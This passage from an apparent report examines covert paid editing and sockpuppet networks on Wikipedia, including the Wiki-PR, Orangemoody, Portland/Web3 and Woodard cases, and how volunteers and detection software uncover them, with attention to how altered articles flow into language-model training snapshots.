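The change does not seem to have disrupted routine work against vandalism. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before and after the launch on English and Spanish Wikipedia, Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons. It found no significant change in the rate of edits, the share made by logged-out users, or the total number of blocks, though blocks of addresses made up a smaller share of that total. These measures do not show whether people still notice when an institution, such as a ministry, rewrites its own article.

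### What outside investigators can still find

A trusted volunteer can still list recent edits from a chosen address range, which was the main part of what CongressEdits did, but publishing the results is more restricted. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Foundation explicitly barred administrators from connecting a temporary account to its address in the public reason for a block.

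The rules allow volunteers to mention an internet provider or a general location when they reasonably believe it necessary, unless the detail is precise enough to help identify the person. Volunteers might therefore be allowed to name a parliament with thousands of network users, but probably not a company with six employees. Journalists now depend on a volunteer's judgement for information they could once look up themselves.

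The loss is greatest for edits that take a long time to discover, because the Foundation keeps the address behind a temporary account's edit for only 90 days. If an employee at Corbel changed the death toll using a temporary account and someone questioned the edit three years later, even an administrator could no longer look up the network. Under the old system, anyone could still have found the address in the page history.

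The addresses on older edits remain public, however, because the Foundation did not apply temporary accounts retroactively. Anyone could build a new WikiScanner covering the 18 years after Griffith's ended, although it would need records of who held each address at the time. For newer edits, outsiders can still compare which articles accounts edit and what they change, and the rules allow anyone to publish such a comparison if it doesn't rely on the hidden addresses.

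## Paid editing by public relations firms and account networks

Investigators can trace an edit to a company's office only if someone there made it. A company can instead pay an outsider who has a registered account, and the page history then shows only a user name. Wikipedia allows paid editing if the editor declares who is paying, so investigators focus on paid editors who don't declare this.

Paid editing of Wikipedia began openly. In August 2006 Gregory Kohs, a market researcher in Pennsylvania, founded MyWikiBiz, a company that offered to write inexpensive articles for businesses. He announced it in a press release, and Wikipedia blocked his account a few days later. Kohs recalled Jimmy Wales telling him by phone that the business was "antithetical" to the encyclopedia's mission. Later firms still advertised the service but hid the accounts they used for editing.

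### From the client to the page

Suppose Corbel Dyeworks wants readers to hear less about its 1987 fire, and its managers raise this with the public relations firm that already handles the company's press. Clients do make such requests. Six former employees of Portland Communications, a London firm, told reporters that Qatar had asked Portland to edit the country's article so that readers would not see the criticism straight away, according to *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, a newsletter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom. Other firms seek out customers, as Wiki-PR, a Texas company, did through aggressive email marketing.

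A public relations firm can edit its clients' articles itself, which is cheap but exposes the firm if someone traces even one computer. Bell Pottinger, then one of Britain's largest public relations companies, made hundreds of changes to its clients' articles in a year, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Revealed* (2011). One account, Biggleswiki, which the reporters traced to a Bell Pottinger computer, had removed a mention of a client's drugs conviction from his university days.

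Hiring a subcontractor distances a public relations firm from the edits made for its clients. Wikipedia's volunteers had caught Portland editing for clients some years earlier, and the firm then hired a subcontractor, according to the Bureau. One former employee recalled that "the question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught". In Corbel's case, the client might never learn the subcontractor's name, though the subcontractor might know the client's.

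The subcontractor needs several accounts because a volunteer who caught a single account polishing Corbel's article could find the other clients in its list of contributions. Spreading the work over a dozen accounts, each with some unrelated edits, makes each account's list less revealing. These accounts are sockpuppets, which one person or group runs while pretending to be separate people.

Crudely removing sourced text is likely to fail, and the people who sell edits know it. In 2020 two volunteers, Jules* and 0x010C, published an investigation of paid editing on French Wikipedia. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) reports that one agency had told them it could not remove well-sourced criticism because moderators would put it back, but offered to hide the criticism inside new positive text. For Corbel, that might mean keeping the sentence about the fourteen deaths but placing it in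 the middle of a long new passage on workplace safety. Some of the firms did try to remove sourced text, and the paid editors had also worked on English Wikipedia. François Jeanne-Beylot, who founded two of the companies involved and whose accounts volunteers blocked, told Le Monde that his firm only trained companies.

Small edits also tend to last. Alberto Fittarelli, who studies influence operations at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, explained that such edits make a story credible because people hardly notice them (Citizen Lab, *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires*, 2026).

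Favorable text added to Wikipedia needs sources, and a public relations firm can create them. Wiki-PR placed articles on websites that accept contributions from anyone, then cited them in Wikipedia. A volunteer who checked the footnote would find a page that supported the sentence. The practice also gave investigators a lead, because articles about Wiki-PR's clients repeatedly cited the same few websites. A planted source can affect a language model both through the Wikipedia article that cites it and directly, since a web crawl may collect the source even if volunteers remove the citation.

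The last service is maintaining the article after it has been edited. Anyone can rewrite it later, so a one-off edit is worth little to a client paying thousands. The New York Times wrote in 2014 that Wiki-PR's paid accounts were ready to respond quickly to edits that departed from what the client wanted. If three accounts on a talk page all prefer the softer version, a volunteer who disagrees seems outnumbered, although one person may control all three.

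### Wiki-PR

Jordan French and Darius Fisher founded Wiki-PR in 2010. In its marketing, the company claimed to have administrators in its network and to manage the Wikipedia presence of more than 12,000 clients. Both claims may be exaggerated, but the operation was large. Ribeiro's *Wikipedia blocks 381 user accounts for dishonest editing* recalls that the Wikimedia Foundation had described a consulting company that used concealed accounts to create, edit or maintain thousands of articles for clients.

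Volunteers began investigating the accounts in 2012. Four of Wiki-PR's customers then spoke anonymously to The Daily Dot, a news site, and two more, including the travel company Priceline, spoke openly to Vice. The interviews confirmed that Wiki-PR was behind the edits. By October 2013 administrators had blocked or banned more than 250 accounts, and on October 25 the community banned the company and its owners, employees and contractors from editing.

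French disputed the charge of sockpuppetry, telling The Wall Street Journal that the company paid hundreds of other editors and that they were real people. Even if that was true, the editing still broke Wikipedia's rules, which also forbid recruiting people to back one's side in a dispute. French conceded only that the company had sometimes made "bad calls" about which clients deserved an article.

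In November 2013 the Foundation's lawyers sent Wiki-PR a letter demanding that it stop. French said the company was working with the Foundation to resolve the matter, but the Foundation denied negotiating. Former employees of Status Labs, which French and Fisher had started in 2012, told The Wall Street Journal in 2019 that the firm had kept editing clients' articles after the ban. Wiki-PR's website was still advertising in June 2025.

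### Orangemoody

The Orangemoody network, which volunteers named after the first account they found, sold Wikipedia articles to people who had already tried and failed to get one. Newcomers can submit a draft article for experienced editors to review, and the reviewers reject drafts that read like advertising. The group looked for customers by searching for rejected drafts and deleted articles about businesses and individuals.

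Someone then contacted the customer, sometimes posing as an administrator, and offered to get the article published for a fee. Once it was live, the group asked for more money to protect it. *Wikipedia blocks accounts linked to paid edits* (2015) reported that the volunteers who led the investigation thought some tactics were malicious and might amount to extortion. The operators may also have helped delete some of the articles in the first place.

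After an investigation of about two months, administrators blocked 381 accounts at the end of August 2015 and deleted more than 200 articles that the accounts had created. Wikipedia snapshots from before the deletion may still contain those articles.

Most paid editing alters text for a client at the expense of readers. Orangemoody also cheated its clients, so they had a reason to complain that satisfied Wiki-PR clients would not have had.

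### Portland Communications and Web3 Consulting

The third operation was much smaller. In January 2026 the Bureau alleged that Portland had paid for hidden edits through a subcontractor, Web3 Consulting. The reporter, Claire Wilmot, described a network of 26 sockpuppets controlled by one person, which Wikipedia eventually banned on suspicion of paid editing, according to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*. Administrators blocked the first account in 2020, but the full network was not discovered until 2024, after almost a decade.

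It still took a year and a half of reporting to connect the accounts with Portland and its clients. The Bureau spent months winning the trust of former employees, because people in public relations usually sign strict non-disclosure agreements. The clients it named included the government of Qatar and one of the factions competing to govern Libya. Portland and Qatar did not respond to its questions.

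| Operation | Accounts | Known period | Main technique | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PR | More than 250 | From 2010, with mass blocks in 2013 | Writing and guarding clients' articles, with planted sources | Volunteers investigated from 2012, and customers talked to reporters |
| Orangemoody | 381 | Start unclear, with mass blocks in 2015 | Selling publication to rejected applicants, then charging for protection | Volunteers investigated for about two months |
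| Web3 Consulting | 26 | Almost a decade, with first blocks in 2020 and full exposure in 2024 | Rewording, burying or removing criticism | Volunteers banned the network, and former Portland employees talked to reporters |

Of the three networks, the one with the fewest accounts lasted longest, as far as is known. A plausible reason is that fewer accounts leave fewer edits to compare. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the table can't include networks that nobody has found.

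Portland's founder, Tim Allan, had become communications chief to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, by the time the story appeared. He resigned in February 2026. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* links his resignation to the allegations, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it.

### How the AGRA article changed

The clearest record of the network's methods is the article on AGRA, an organisation in Nairobi that promotes commercial seeds and fertilizer to small farmers in Africa. AGRA originally stood for the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa. The Gates Foundation is a major backer.

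AGRA aimed to double the productivity and incomes of 30 million farming households and halve food insecurity by 2020. That year, Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, published a study that found AGRA was failing to meet these goals. The article on AGRA later cited the study in a section on evaluations.

An account named Abelina Müller removed the "Goals" section and moved its contents to a new one, which it misspelled "Stretegy". It changed the end date from 2020 to 2021, and less ambitious goals replaced the old ones, according to The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026), which Wise wrote himself. With the old date, someone reading the article at the end of 2020 would have seen that time was up and might have asked what the programme had achieved, but the new date gave AGRA another year.

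Another account, Sw33t3stCl3mentin3, deleted the section on evaluations, including Wise's study, and replaced it with a "Publications" section that listed only AGRA's own reports.

Neither edit required an obvious lie. AGRA had published the reports on the new list. The smaller goals may also have had some basis, because a 2022 evaluation by the consulting firm Mathematica, funded by AGRA's donors, measured AGRA against a target of 9 million smallholders and found that it had missed that target too. The new date is the most doubtful part, since it concealed that an earlier deadline had passed. But a volunteer with a source for 2021 could have found the sentence supported, and nothing left on the page would have prompted them to search for the study.

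Changing "fourteen" to "four" in the Corbel case adds a false statement to the training text that competes with true ones elsewhere, while deleting the study only removes one place where a model could have learned that AGRA missed its goals. Software that generates quiz questions from articles could still produce one about the target year, with 2021 as the answer, but not one about the deleted evaluation. AGRA has had far more coverage than an obscure dye factory, so a model could still learn about the criticism from other pages.

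The network made these edits in 2020 and 2021, and volunteers restored the study after the Bureau published its findings. If the study was missing that whole time, at least 48 monthly snapshots lacked it, including the March 2023 snapshot that Olmo 3's developers used and the March 2025 snapshot in the Common Pile. The article contained other criticism for at least part of that time.

In a July 2021 edit that Wise found later, someone without an account deleted a long section called "Critiques", which covered genetically modified crops, dependence on chemicals and the Gates Foundation's influence, and added a defence of AGRA's policy on modified crops. Volunteers reverted the edit the same day. The Elephant suggests that they had become suspicious of promotional changes to the article. The edit was also recorded under an IP address rather than a user name, and automated tools and patrollers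 check such edits more closely. Wilmot did not link this edit to Web3, and neither Wise nor U.S. Right to Know identifies who made it.

### Who takes responsibility

AGRA confirmed it had hired Portland but said it had "no knowledge of, nor any association with, Web3 Consulting", according to U.S. Right to Know. It added that its own communications team was supposed to handle any authorised updates to its article and that it could not account for every edit to a public site. The Gates Foundation, which had also worked with Portland, did not answer Wilmot but later told Wise that it "was not involved in any effort to edit Wikipedia pages related to AGRA".

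All these statements could be true, because a client can ask a firm to improve its reputation without asking how, and the firm can pass the job to another firm or person. Wilmot could show what the accounts had done to the article, but it remains unclear whether the work was for AGRA or the Gates Foundation.

Some of those reporting the case have a stake in it. Wise is writing about the removal of his own study, and he has written for U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of AGRA. The edits are in the public page history, so the argument about them doesn't depend on his word. He is less reliable on Wikipedia's rules. He writes that AGRA's staff would also have broken the terms of use by editing the article. The conflict-of-interest guideline strongly discourages such edits, but the terms forbid them only if the staff don't disclose their employer.

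In March 2026 Elon Musk endorsed a post on X that used the investigation to call Wikipedia corrupt to its core. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism replied that its reporting had shown how difficult it is to make paid edits that break the rules, and quoted Wilmot as saying that "it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia". The AGRA article supports a narrower claim. Inserting a falsehood may be hard, but two accounts removed a sound study from that article and left the page looking tidy.

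### The disclosure rule

Before 2014, volunteers who suspected paid editing generally had to prove something else, such as sockpuppetry or advertising. After the Wiki-PR case, the Wikimedia Foundation changed its terms of use, which since June 2014 have required anyone who edits for pay to disclose the employer, the client and any other relevant affiliation. The rule covers comments on talk pages as well as changes to articles.

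An administrator who can show that an account is editing for undisclosed pay does not have to show that its text is false or unfair. That would help with edits like those to the AGRA article, where each sentence could be defended. The administrator still has to prove that someone paid, which is harder.

Paid editors can make the disclosure on their own user page, on the article's talk page or in the edit summary, according to Notabilias' *Where the disclosure has to go* (2026). Notabilias sells Wikipedia services, but it sensibly observes that hardly anyone opens a user page unless they are already suspicious, whereas everyone who visits the talk page can see a notice at the top.

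All three places are outside the article, so someone who reads only the article will not see the disclosure. Most language models will not be trained on it either. Corpus builders who keep only article text discard user pages, talk pages and edit summaries, so a properly declared edit by Corbel's publicist looks the same in the training data as a sentence by an unpaid volunteer.

In May 2012, the higher regional court in Munich upheld a ruling against a company that a competitor had sued for editing a German Wikipedia article about frankincense products. The court treated the edits as covert advertising and held that disclosure on user and talk pages was not enough, because readers could not be expected to search those pages for an editor's employer. A company that followed Wikipedia's disclosure rule might therefore still violate German competition law.

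### Codes of conduct in public relations

The public relations profession's rules are stricter than Wikipedia's. After the Bell Pottinger affair, the Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR), the British professional body, worked with Wikimedia UK, a charity that supports Wikipedia, on advice for its members. Roger Bamkin, who chaired the charity, called attempts to hide an editor's identity unethical and counterproductive, according to CIPR. The result, CIPR's *Wikipedia Best Practice Guidance* (2012), aimed to teach members to protect a client's reputation "openly and transparently". The guidance's main rule, Communicate magazine (2012) reported, was that members should suggest amendments to Wikipedia's editors rather than directly edit an article about a client or employer.

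In 2014 a group of American and international firms made a similar pledge. They acknowledged that some in their industry had damaged relations with Wikipedia, and promised to follow its policies, investigate possible violations in their own firms and advise clients to do the same. The list published by CIPR includes the institute itself and eleven firms, among them Edelman, Ketchum and Ogilvy & Mather, but not Portland.

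When the allegations against Portland appeared, CIPR repeated that practitioners must never edit an article for a client except to remove vandalism, according to Ethical Marketing News' *CIPR raises concerns over PR firm's unethical editing of Wikipedia*. Alastair McCapra, CIPR's chief executive, called such editing unethical and incompatible with the institute's code. The code binds only members, and a subcontractor who runs 26 accounts has little reason to join.

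The dates do not suggest that these rules deterred the people most determined to break them. If Web3's network had been running for almost a decade when it was exposed in 2024, it did nearly all of its work after the disclosure rule and the industry's pledge. The rules may have persuaded more cautious firms to stop, but a count of scandals would not show this.

### The case for open proposals

Wikipedia gives companies a legitimate way to change an article. Suppose the newspaper that reported fourteen deaths at Corbel had printed a correction a week later, lowering the number to twelve. The company's publicist could go to the article's talk page, state who was paying, link to the correction and ask for the change. A volunteer would read the source and make the edit. If the publicist asked to change the number to four without a source, the volunteer would refuse, and the request would remain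 on the talk page for others to see.

The best argument for this arrangement is that companies often know about errors first and have a reason to report them. Volunteers also write about what interests them, so they may never cover a subject like a dye factory. Kohs complained in 2007 that around 130 of America's thousand largest companies had no article. Under a complete ban on paid contributions, a company with a real grievance would have to either put up with the error or hire someone like Web3.

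CIPR takes the same view. Paul Wilkinson, who co-wrote CIPR's *How to Avoid PR Disasters on Wikipedia*, advises practitioners to raise inaccurate or outdated text openly through Wikipedia's discussion channels.

A drawback of proposing edits openly is that it takes up the time of unpaid volunteers. In January 2007 Rick Jelliffe, an Australian software engineer, revealed that Microsoft had offered to pay him to edit articles on two competing document standards. Microsoft said that the articles contained mistakes and that it had already failed to get volunteers' attention. It had also agreed not to review Jelliffe's changes. Wales objected, and said the company should have published a paper on the subject and linked to it from Wikipedia. If volunteers ignored the paper too, following the rules would not get the articles corrected.

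A series of accurate requests can also bias an article. Corbel could ask for ten well-sourced additions about its charity work and never mention the fire. A volunteer who checks each request against its source would approve all ten. Disclosure helps because volunteers then know that the requests come from one side and that they need to check the balance of the whole article as well as each new addition.

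### Demand from AI answers

Publicists now sell Wikipedia as a way to appear in chatbots' answers. In *Wikipedia Decides Your AI Brand*, Torossian (2026) tells companies that the site is a crucial source for AI citations and that most brands' articles are thin or outdated. The piece appeared on a public relations news site that also promotes "generative engine optimization", the business of getting clients into AI answers. It is good evidence of what sellers tell their clients, but it doesn't show how many clients have started paying for edits as a result.

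The Elephant, which is critical of the trade, similarly argues that schemes such as Portland's arose because powerful organisations noticed how much AI summaries rely on Wikipedia. This explanation does not fit the AGRA edits, which the network made in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The requests to soften criticism of Qatar before the 2022 World Cup also fit the older motive of influencing Wikipedia's readers. Wiki-PR was already claiming its 12,000 clients nine years before ChatGPT appeared.

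Wilmot told Wise that Wikipedia is among the top two sources of training data for language models. It is not among the top two by volume in the large training mixes with published figures, such as those for GPT-3 and Olmo 3. A client who wants to change what a chatbot tells people today would get a quicker result through retrieval than through training data.

A rise in demand for paid editing would also be hard to measure by counting blocked accounts. Administrators might block more accounts because paid editing had grown or because detection had improved, and the count would omit clients whose paid editing was disclosed.

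## How hidden account networks are found

A volunteer who suspects that one person controls several accounts can open a sockpuppet investigation, a public case in which other volunteers compare the accounts. They rely mainly on the accounts' public edits. A small group of vetted volunteers, the CheckUsers, can also look up network addresses and device data, but only if the public evidence suggests a connection. These investigations have exposed networks of hundreds of accounts, in one case after more than a decade.

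### A candidate's page before the 2026 midterms

On September 21, 2026, six weeks before the US midterm elections, the account 4hgoat rewrote the "Political positions" section of the article on Amish Shah, the Democratic candidate in Arizona's 1st congressional district. The edit removed a description of Shah as a moderate who worked with the other party, and added mentions of his part in a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and his past support for Medicare for All. A week later, the account added that opponents had described Shah as a socialist.

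The edits matched how Republicans were portraying Shah, according to *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an article in Indicator, a publication about online deception. The party's committee for House races had called his health plan a "socialist government takeover" and circulated video of the panel. As with AGRA's article, a volunteer who checked each new statement could have found support for it, but the slant came from what 4hgoat had removed.

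An administrator restored the earlier wording on October 8. By then, the rewritten text had been up in some form for two and a half weeks, and people had viewed the page about 10,800 times. The monthly snapshot dated October 1 fell within that period, so it probably contains some version of the rewrite.

### Building a public case

According to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, anyone who opens an investigation must link to specific edits that suggest the accounts are connected. Investigators look for accounts that edit the same unusual set of articles, use the same odd phrases, or are active at the same hours. They also look for one account restoring text that another added.

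How much a similarity proves depends on how rare it is. If E is the similarity, it multiplies the odds that two accounts have the same operator by

P(E | same operator) / P(E | different operators).

Suppose two accounts both write "Corbell Dieworks" when they summarise their edits to the Corbel article. If half of all pairs run by one person would share that misspelling, but only one in 500 unrelated pairs would, it raises the odds that one person runs both accounts 250-fold. A shared interest in dye factories might only triple those odds. Investigators don't normally calculate this, but it explains why one strange phrase shared by two edits can outweigh a long list of common interests. Investigators can also easily count one similarity several times. For example, two Arizona voters who dislike the same candidate will share a subject, a time zone and an opinion without having met.

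In the midterm case, some accounts tried to restore text minutes or hours after administrators had blocked earlier accounts for doing the same. Even an unrelated reader who agreed with the text would be unlikely to make the same change so soon after a block.

Investigators want this evidence to be brief. In *How to file a good SPI* (sockpuppet investigation), Blablubbs advises people to assume that the volunteers who handle cases are lazy, and to give them two telling edits rather than a long description without links.

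### What CheckUser can add

Wikipedia's guide to dealing with sockpuppets calls the analysis of behaviour the most important tool. Administrators can block obvious, disruptive sockpuppets on behaviour alone, so many cases never need a technical check. CheckUser is for cases in which the edits suggest a connection between accounts but are not clear enough to justify a block. If the suspect is an administrator, the case goes to the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that makes binding rulings on editors' conduct.

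A CheckUser can see the network addresses an account has used, along with details of the browser and device. A CheckUser can also list the accounts that have edited from a given address, which can reveal sockpuppets nobody had suspected. A wider group of volunteers can see the addresses of temporary accounts, and Sifaoui reports that the rules explicitly let them use a function that reveals these addresses automatically during investigations.

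Each possible result has more than one explanation.

| Technical result | How one person could cause it | How two people could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Same address, same device details | Switching accounts on one computer | Sharing a computer at home or in a library |
| Same address, different devices | Using a laptop and a phone on one connection | Working in the same office |
| Different addresses, same device details | Editing from home and from a café | Owning the same popular phone |
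| Different addresses, different devices | Editing on a second device through a proxy | Having no connection at all |

A match is stronger evidence that accounts are linked if few people share the network and the device is unusual. Mobile providers often put many customers behind one address, so a match on a mobile network may be weak evidence. A proxy, which relays a user's traffic and hides their own address, can make one person in Prague appear to be editing from Seoul and London.

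Under the rules in Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet cases, CheckUsers refuse to check people who want to prove their innocence. The last row of the table also shows why, since someone with a second phone and a proxy would pass the test.

The data also expires, normally after about 90 days, as it does for temporary accounts. Volunteers call an account "stale" when it has not been active recently enough to check. Blablubbs says changes to the tool sometimes make data available on accounts that have not edited for months or even years, but this becomes less likely with time. A person who reports an old account therefore needs a case that can succeed on behavioural evidence alone.

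### The finding

A CheckUser reports how likely the accounts are to be connected, and almost never discloses their IP addresses publicly. An administrator or a clerk (a volunteer who helps run the cases) weighs this finding together with the accounts' behaviour. If they find sockpuppetry, an administrator blocks the accounts.

Administrators blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts. Mantzarlis reports that some were linked by shared devices and locations, and others by attempts to restore deleted text. Nine of the accounts had made 163 edits to pages tied to competitive races in the ten weeks before the election. Most of the nine had tried to alter candidates' pages in five Republican-held districts that Democrats hoped to win.

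This is good evidence of a coordinated effort to influence what voters read, but much weaker evidence about who was behind it. A shared device connects two accounts without connecting either to a campaign, and anyone who followed the races could have copied the Republicans' attack lines. The 10,800 page views also do not show that the text changed anyone's vote.

### The composer with articles in 335 languages

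The midterm accounts repeatedly edited a few articles that drew attention because of the election. A network promoting David Woodard, an American composer and artist, spread its edits across hundreds of language editions and lasted far longer. In late 2024, some editors noticed that Woodard had articles in more languages than any country did. A volunteer called Grnrchst then went through all 335 articles and described the results for The Signpost in *The article in the most languages* (Grnrchst, 2025).

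Grnrchst found that ordinary editors had created only six of the 335 articles. The rest came from one prolific account called Swmmng, from people editing without an account (often through proxies), or from accounts that existed to create one article. The network used as many as 200 accounts and even more proxy addresses.

Between August 2017 and March 2019, Swmmng created articles about Woodard in at least 92 languages, about one every six days. Most were very short and probably machine-translated. On March 11, 2019, another volunteer asked Swmmng about this in a public message. Several articles a day had also been added from proxy addresses, and these additions stopped abruptly the same day. Nobody seems to have pursued the matter.

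The operators were more careful when the campaign resumed in earnest. From December 2021 to June 2025, 183 accounts each created one article about Woodard in one language. Each account set up a user page with a single image, made dozens of small edits to unrelated articles, added the Woodard article, made a dozen or so more small edits, and then stopped editing. To a volunteer on a small edition, this looked like a newcomer who had practiced a little and then written a biography. A volunteer on the edition in Tumbuka, a language spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia, recalled feeling "hope and joy" at the arrival of another native editor.

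The pattern became obvious only when someone compared the language editions. One clue was Woodard's middle name, James, which new articles began to include in 2023. Over the following months, proxies and single-purpose accounts added it to dozens of older articles. Following such clues also led Grnrchst to articles other than the biographies. On English Wikipedia alone, someone had added Woodard's name to at least 93 of these, including those on pliers and the brown pelican.

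Grnrchst concluded that Woodard or someone close to him ran the network, partly because the accounts had uploaded close-up photographs of him and his wife. One dated from early April 2020, during the Czech Republic's pandemic lockdown, when few people could have been near him. A sockpuppet investigation later confirmed the connections between the accounts, but the operator's identity is still an inference.

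Italian Wikipedia had earlier deleted its article and kept it deleted after an account tried to recreate it. Polish Wikipedia had moved a garbled translation out of public view, but another account replaced it within a week. Each edition decides separately which articles to keep, so neither decision applied to the others.

Stewards, volunteers who can act across all the editions, deleted 235 of the articles after Grnrchst posted preliminary findings. Volunteers on the remaining editions then decided whether to keep their own copies, and within about a month of the full report only 20 articles were left. Dataset builders could have copied the deleted articles for years before that. An article created at the end of 2018 and deleted in mid-2025 would have been in nearly 80 monthly snapshots.

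### Software that looks for paid editors

The 183 accounts behaved much like those that software for detecting paid editing is designed to find. Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia*, trained classifiers to recognise articles by undisclosed paid editors. Their examples came from 1,006 accounts that 23 earlier sockpuppet investigations had exposed, plus 98 accounts they identified by hand. For comparison, they used new articles from March 2019 whose creators had made fewer than 200 edits and did not appear to be editing for pay.

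The software used simple features of the article, such as its number of categories, and of its creator, such as the average time between edits. One of the most useful was the share of the creator's edits that were smaller than 10 bytes. Paid editors often make about ten trivial edits to get past the restrictions on newcomers before they create a promotional article.

The software gave a paid article a higher score than an unpaid one 98% of the time. Its average precision was 0.91, so most of the articles near the top of its ranking were paid. It also identified paid editors using only the features of the editor, with results of 94% and 0.92 on the same two measures.

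These results did not carry over well to new articles. A volunteer who had assembled the data and many of the features tried an earlier version of the system on other articles, and it classified half of them as paid. The volunteer reported this in a comment below *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020* (2020), Bayer's review of the study. The published version may have been better, but the earlier version had similar test scores.

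Bayer suggests this may be because the examples represent the habits of a few agencies rather than paid editing in general. A model that learns those habits can do well on a test but fail on an agency whose work it wasn't trained on. Commenters also pointed out that professionals could change their behaviour once they knew what the software measured. Another volunteer replied that amateurs create most of the work, so a tool that caught only them would still leave people more time to deal with the professionals. That is a reasonable argument for using such software to rank cases, provided it doesn't flag too many of them.

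### Software that compares writing

Another approach starts with one suspect and looks for others who write the same way. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, collected 23,610 sockpuppet investigations, of which 13,549 had enough data to use. They compared the short summaries that people write when they save an edit. For each investigation, they also collected summaries by other people who edited the same articles in the same period, so that the software could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

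One suspect's summaries are usually too few to train a model from nothing. The researchers therefore had the model practise on 12,194 past investigations. The software copied the model, trained the copy briefly on one investigation, and then moved the original a fifth of the way towards the copy:

θ ← θ + 0.2(θ′ − θ)

Here θ stands for the original model's internal numbers and θ′ for the copy's. After thousands of repetitions, the model needed only a few examples to adjust to a new writer. The researchers tested it on the remaining 1,355 investigations. In each, the model learned from the account with the most edits and then had to pick out edits by the other sockpuppets.

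The practice raised the probability that the model ranked a sockpuppet's edit above someone else's from 68% to 79%. The model found 71% of the sockpuppets' edits, and 69% of the edits it flagged were theirs. It did badly when people wrote conventional summaries or none. About a quarter of all the edits had no summary, and nearly two-thirds of those came from sockpuppets.

About a third of the edits in the data came from sockpuppets, a far higher share than on Wikipedia as a whole. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged roughly 16% of other people's edits. If one edit in 100 came from a sockpuppet, then in 10,000 edits the model would catch 71 of the 100 sockpuppet edits and wrongly flag about 1,580 others. Only about 4% of the flagged edits would be from sockpuppets. Raszewski and De Kock accept that their system cannot replace human investigators, and suggest using it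 as extra evidence in open cases or to prompt new ones.

Comparing the meaning of edits has a similar problem. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13,483 edits by 1,988 people to articles about Ukraine. Administrators had blocked 855 of these editors, often for sockpuppetry. A language model converted each edit into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Software then averaged the lists for each editor and grouped similar editors into 176 clusters. One cluster of eight editors contained four sockpuppets of a single user, all working on the article about casualties of the war. But in general the clusters reflected what people wrote about, not whether they were breaking the rules, so two honest editors arguing over the same paragraph can look as similar as two sockpuppets.

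Newer AI agents can open page histories and follow a trail from one account to another, as Grnrchst did by hand. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested this ability on several kinds of investigation, including Wikipedia cases. In one task, three accounts revise the same article about a disaster within a short time. In another, an automatic warning appears on an accurate, well-sourced edit. The agents did especially badly on Wikipedia cases when a convincing article conflicted with evidence in the page histories. Current models are stronger than those of early 2026 and may do better.

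Wikimedia's developers have been building software that points CheckUsers to accounts worth a closer look. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* (2025) shows that the developers first called these "suspicious accounts" and changed the name after ten days. The new name is more fitting because such software can help CheckUsers decide where to look but is not accurate enough to justify a block.

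### Volunteer hours and false accusations

A person must examine every suggestion, and there is already a backlog. A May 2024 copy of the investigations page lists 30 cases waiting for a technical check and about 50 more that were open. Some checks happened within hours, but one case from mid-March had received no reply from a clerk or CheckUser after nearly two months. By then, some of the technical data would have been close to expiring. The work also depended on very few people. One of two volunteers had made the latest official edit in about two-thirds of the 70 cases with a completed check.

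English Wikipedia had almost 1,800 administrators in 2011, more than twice as many as it has now. Ryan McGrady, who has analysed two decades of the site's moderation records, also writes in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) that the number of regular contributors has stayed at around 40,000 since 2010, while the encyclopedia has kept growing. There are now nearly 9,000 articles for each administrator.

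Investigators who rush can also block the wrong person. Colleagues, students on one campus and relatives may share a network and an interest, and new editors often make small corrections before writing their first article, so innocent editors can look suspicious. Wikipedia usually advises against notifying the accused when filing a case, so an innocent editor may find out late. Some people also have legitimate reasons to keep two accounts. Someone who writes about a repressive government may use a separate account for safety, and Raszewski and De Kock warn that their software could expose them.

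Wrongful blocks are hard to count. Raszewski and De Kock could not even calculate how often accusations lead to a finding of guilt, because Wikipedia does not archive unsuccessful accusations together. McGrady found that changes in moderation seemed to favour article quality while making it harder to recruit and keep new volunteers. Stricter checks could therefore reduce the number of volunteers available to carry them out.

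### Text that remains after a block

Blocking an account stops it from editing but leaves its earlier edits in place, so someone has to review them and decide what to keep. This was fairly easy with the Shah article, because an administrator could restore a known earlier version. It is harder when other people have built on the altered text for years, since a simple revert would remove their work too.

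Some of a sockpuppet's work may also be worth keeping. Grnrchst credits Swmmng with improving English Wikipedia's coverage of Czech art. Deleting all of Swmmng's work would have been quick but would have lost those articles, while checking each contribution takes time that volunteers may not have. The dispute over what to do with banned editors' text extends well beyond sockpuppets. ADL's *Damage Done* complains that much of this text remains unreviewed, though the ADL is an advocacy group that has campaigned against some of those editors.

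New snapshots also keep copying such text, and nothing in an article shows that an administrator has since blocked the account that added it. If an administrator blocks the Corbel employee's account for something else and nobody checks its old edits, the article will still give the number of deaths as four.

### Networks that nobody has found

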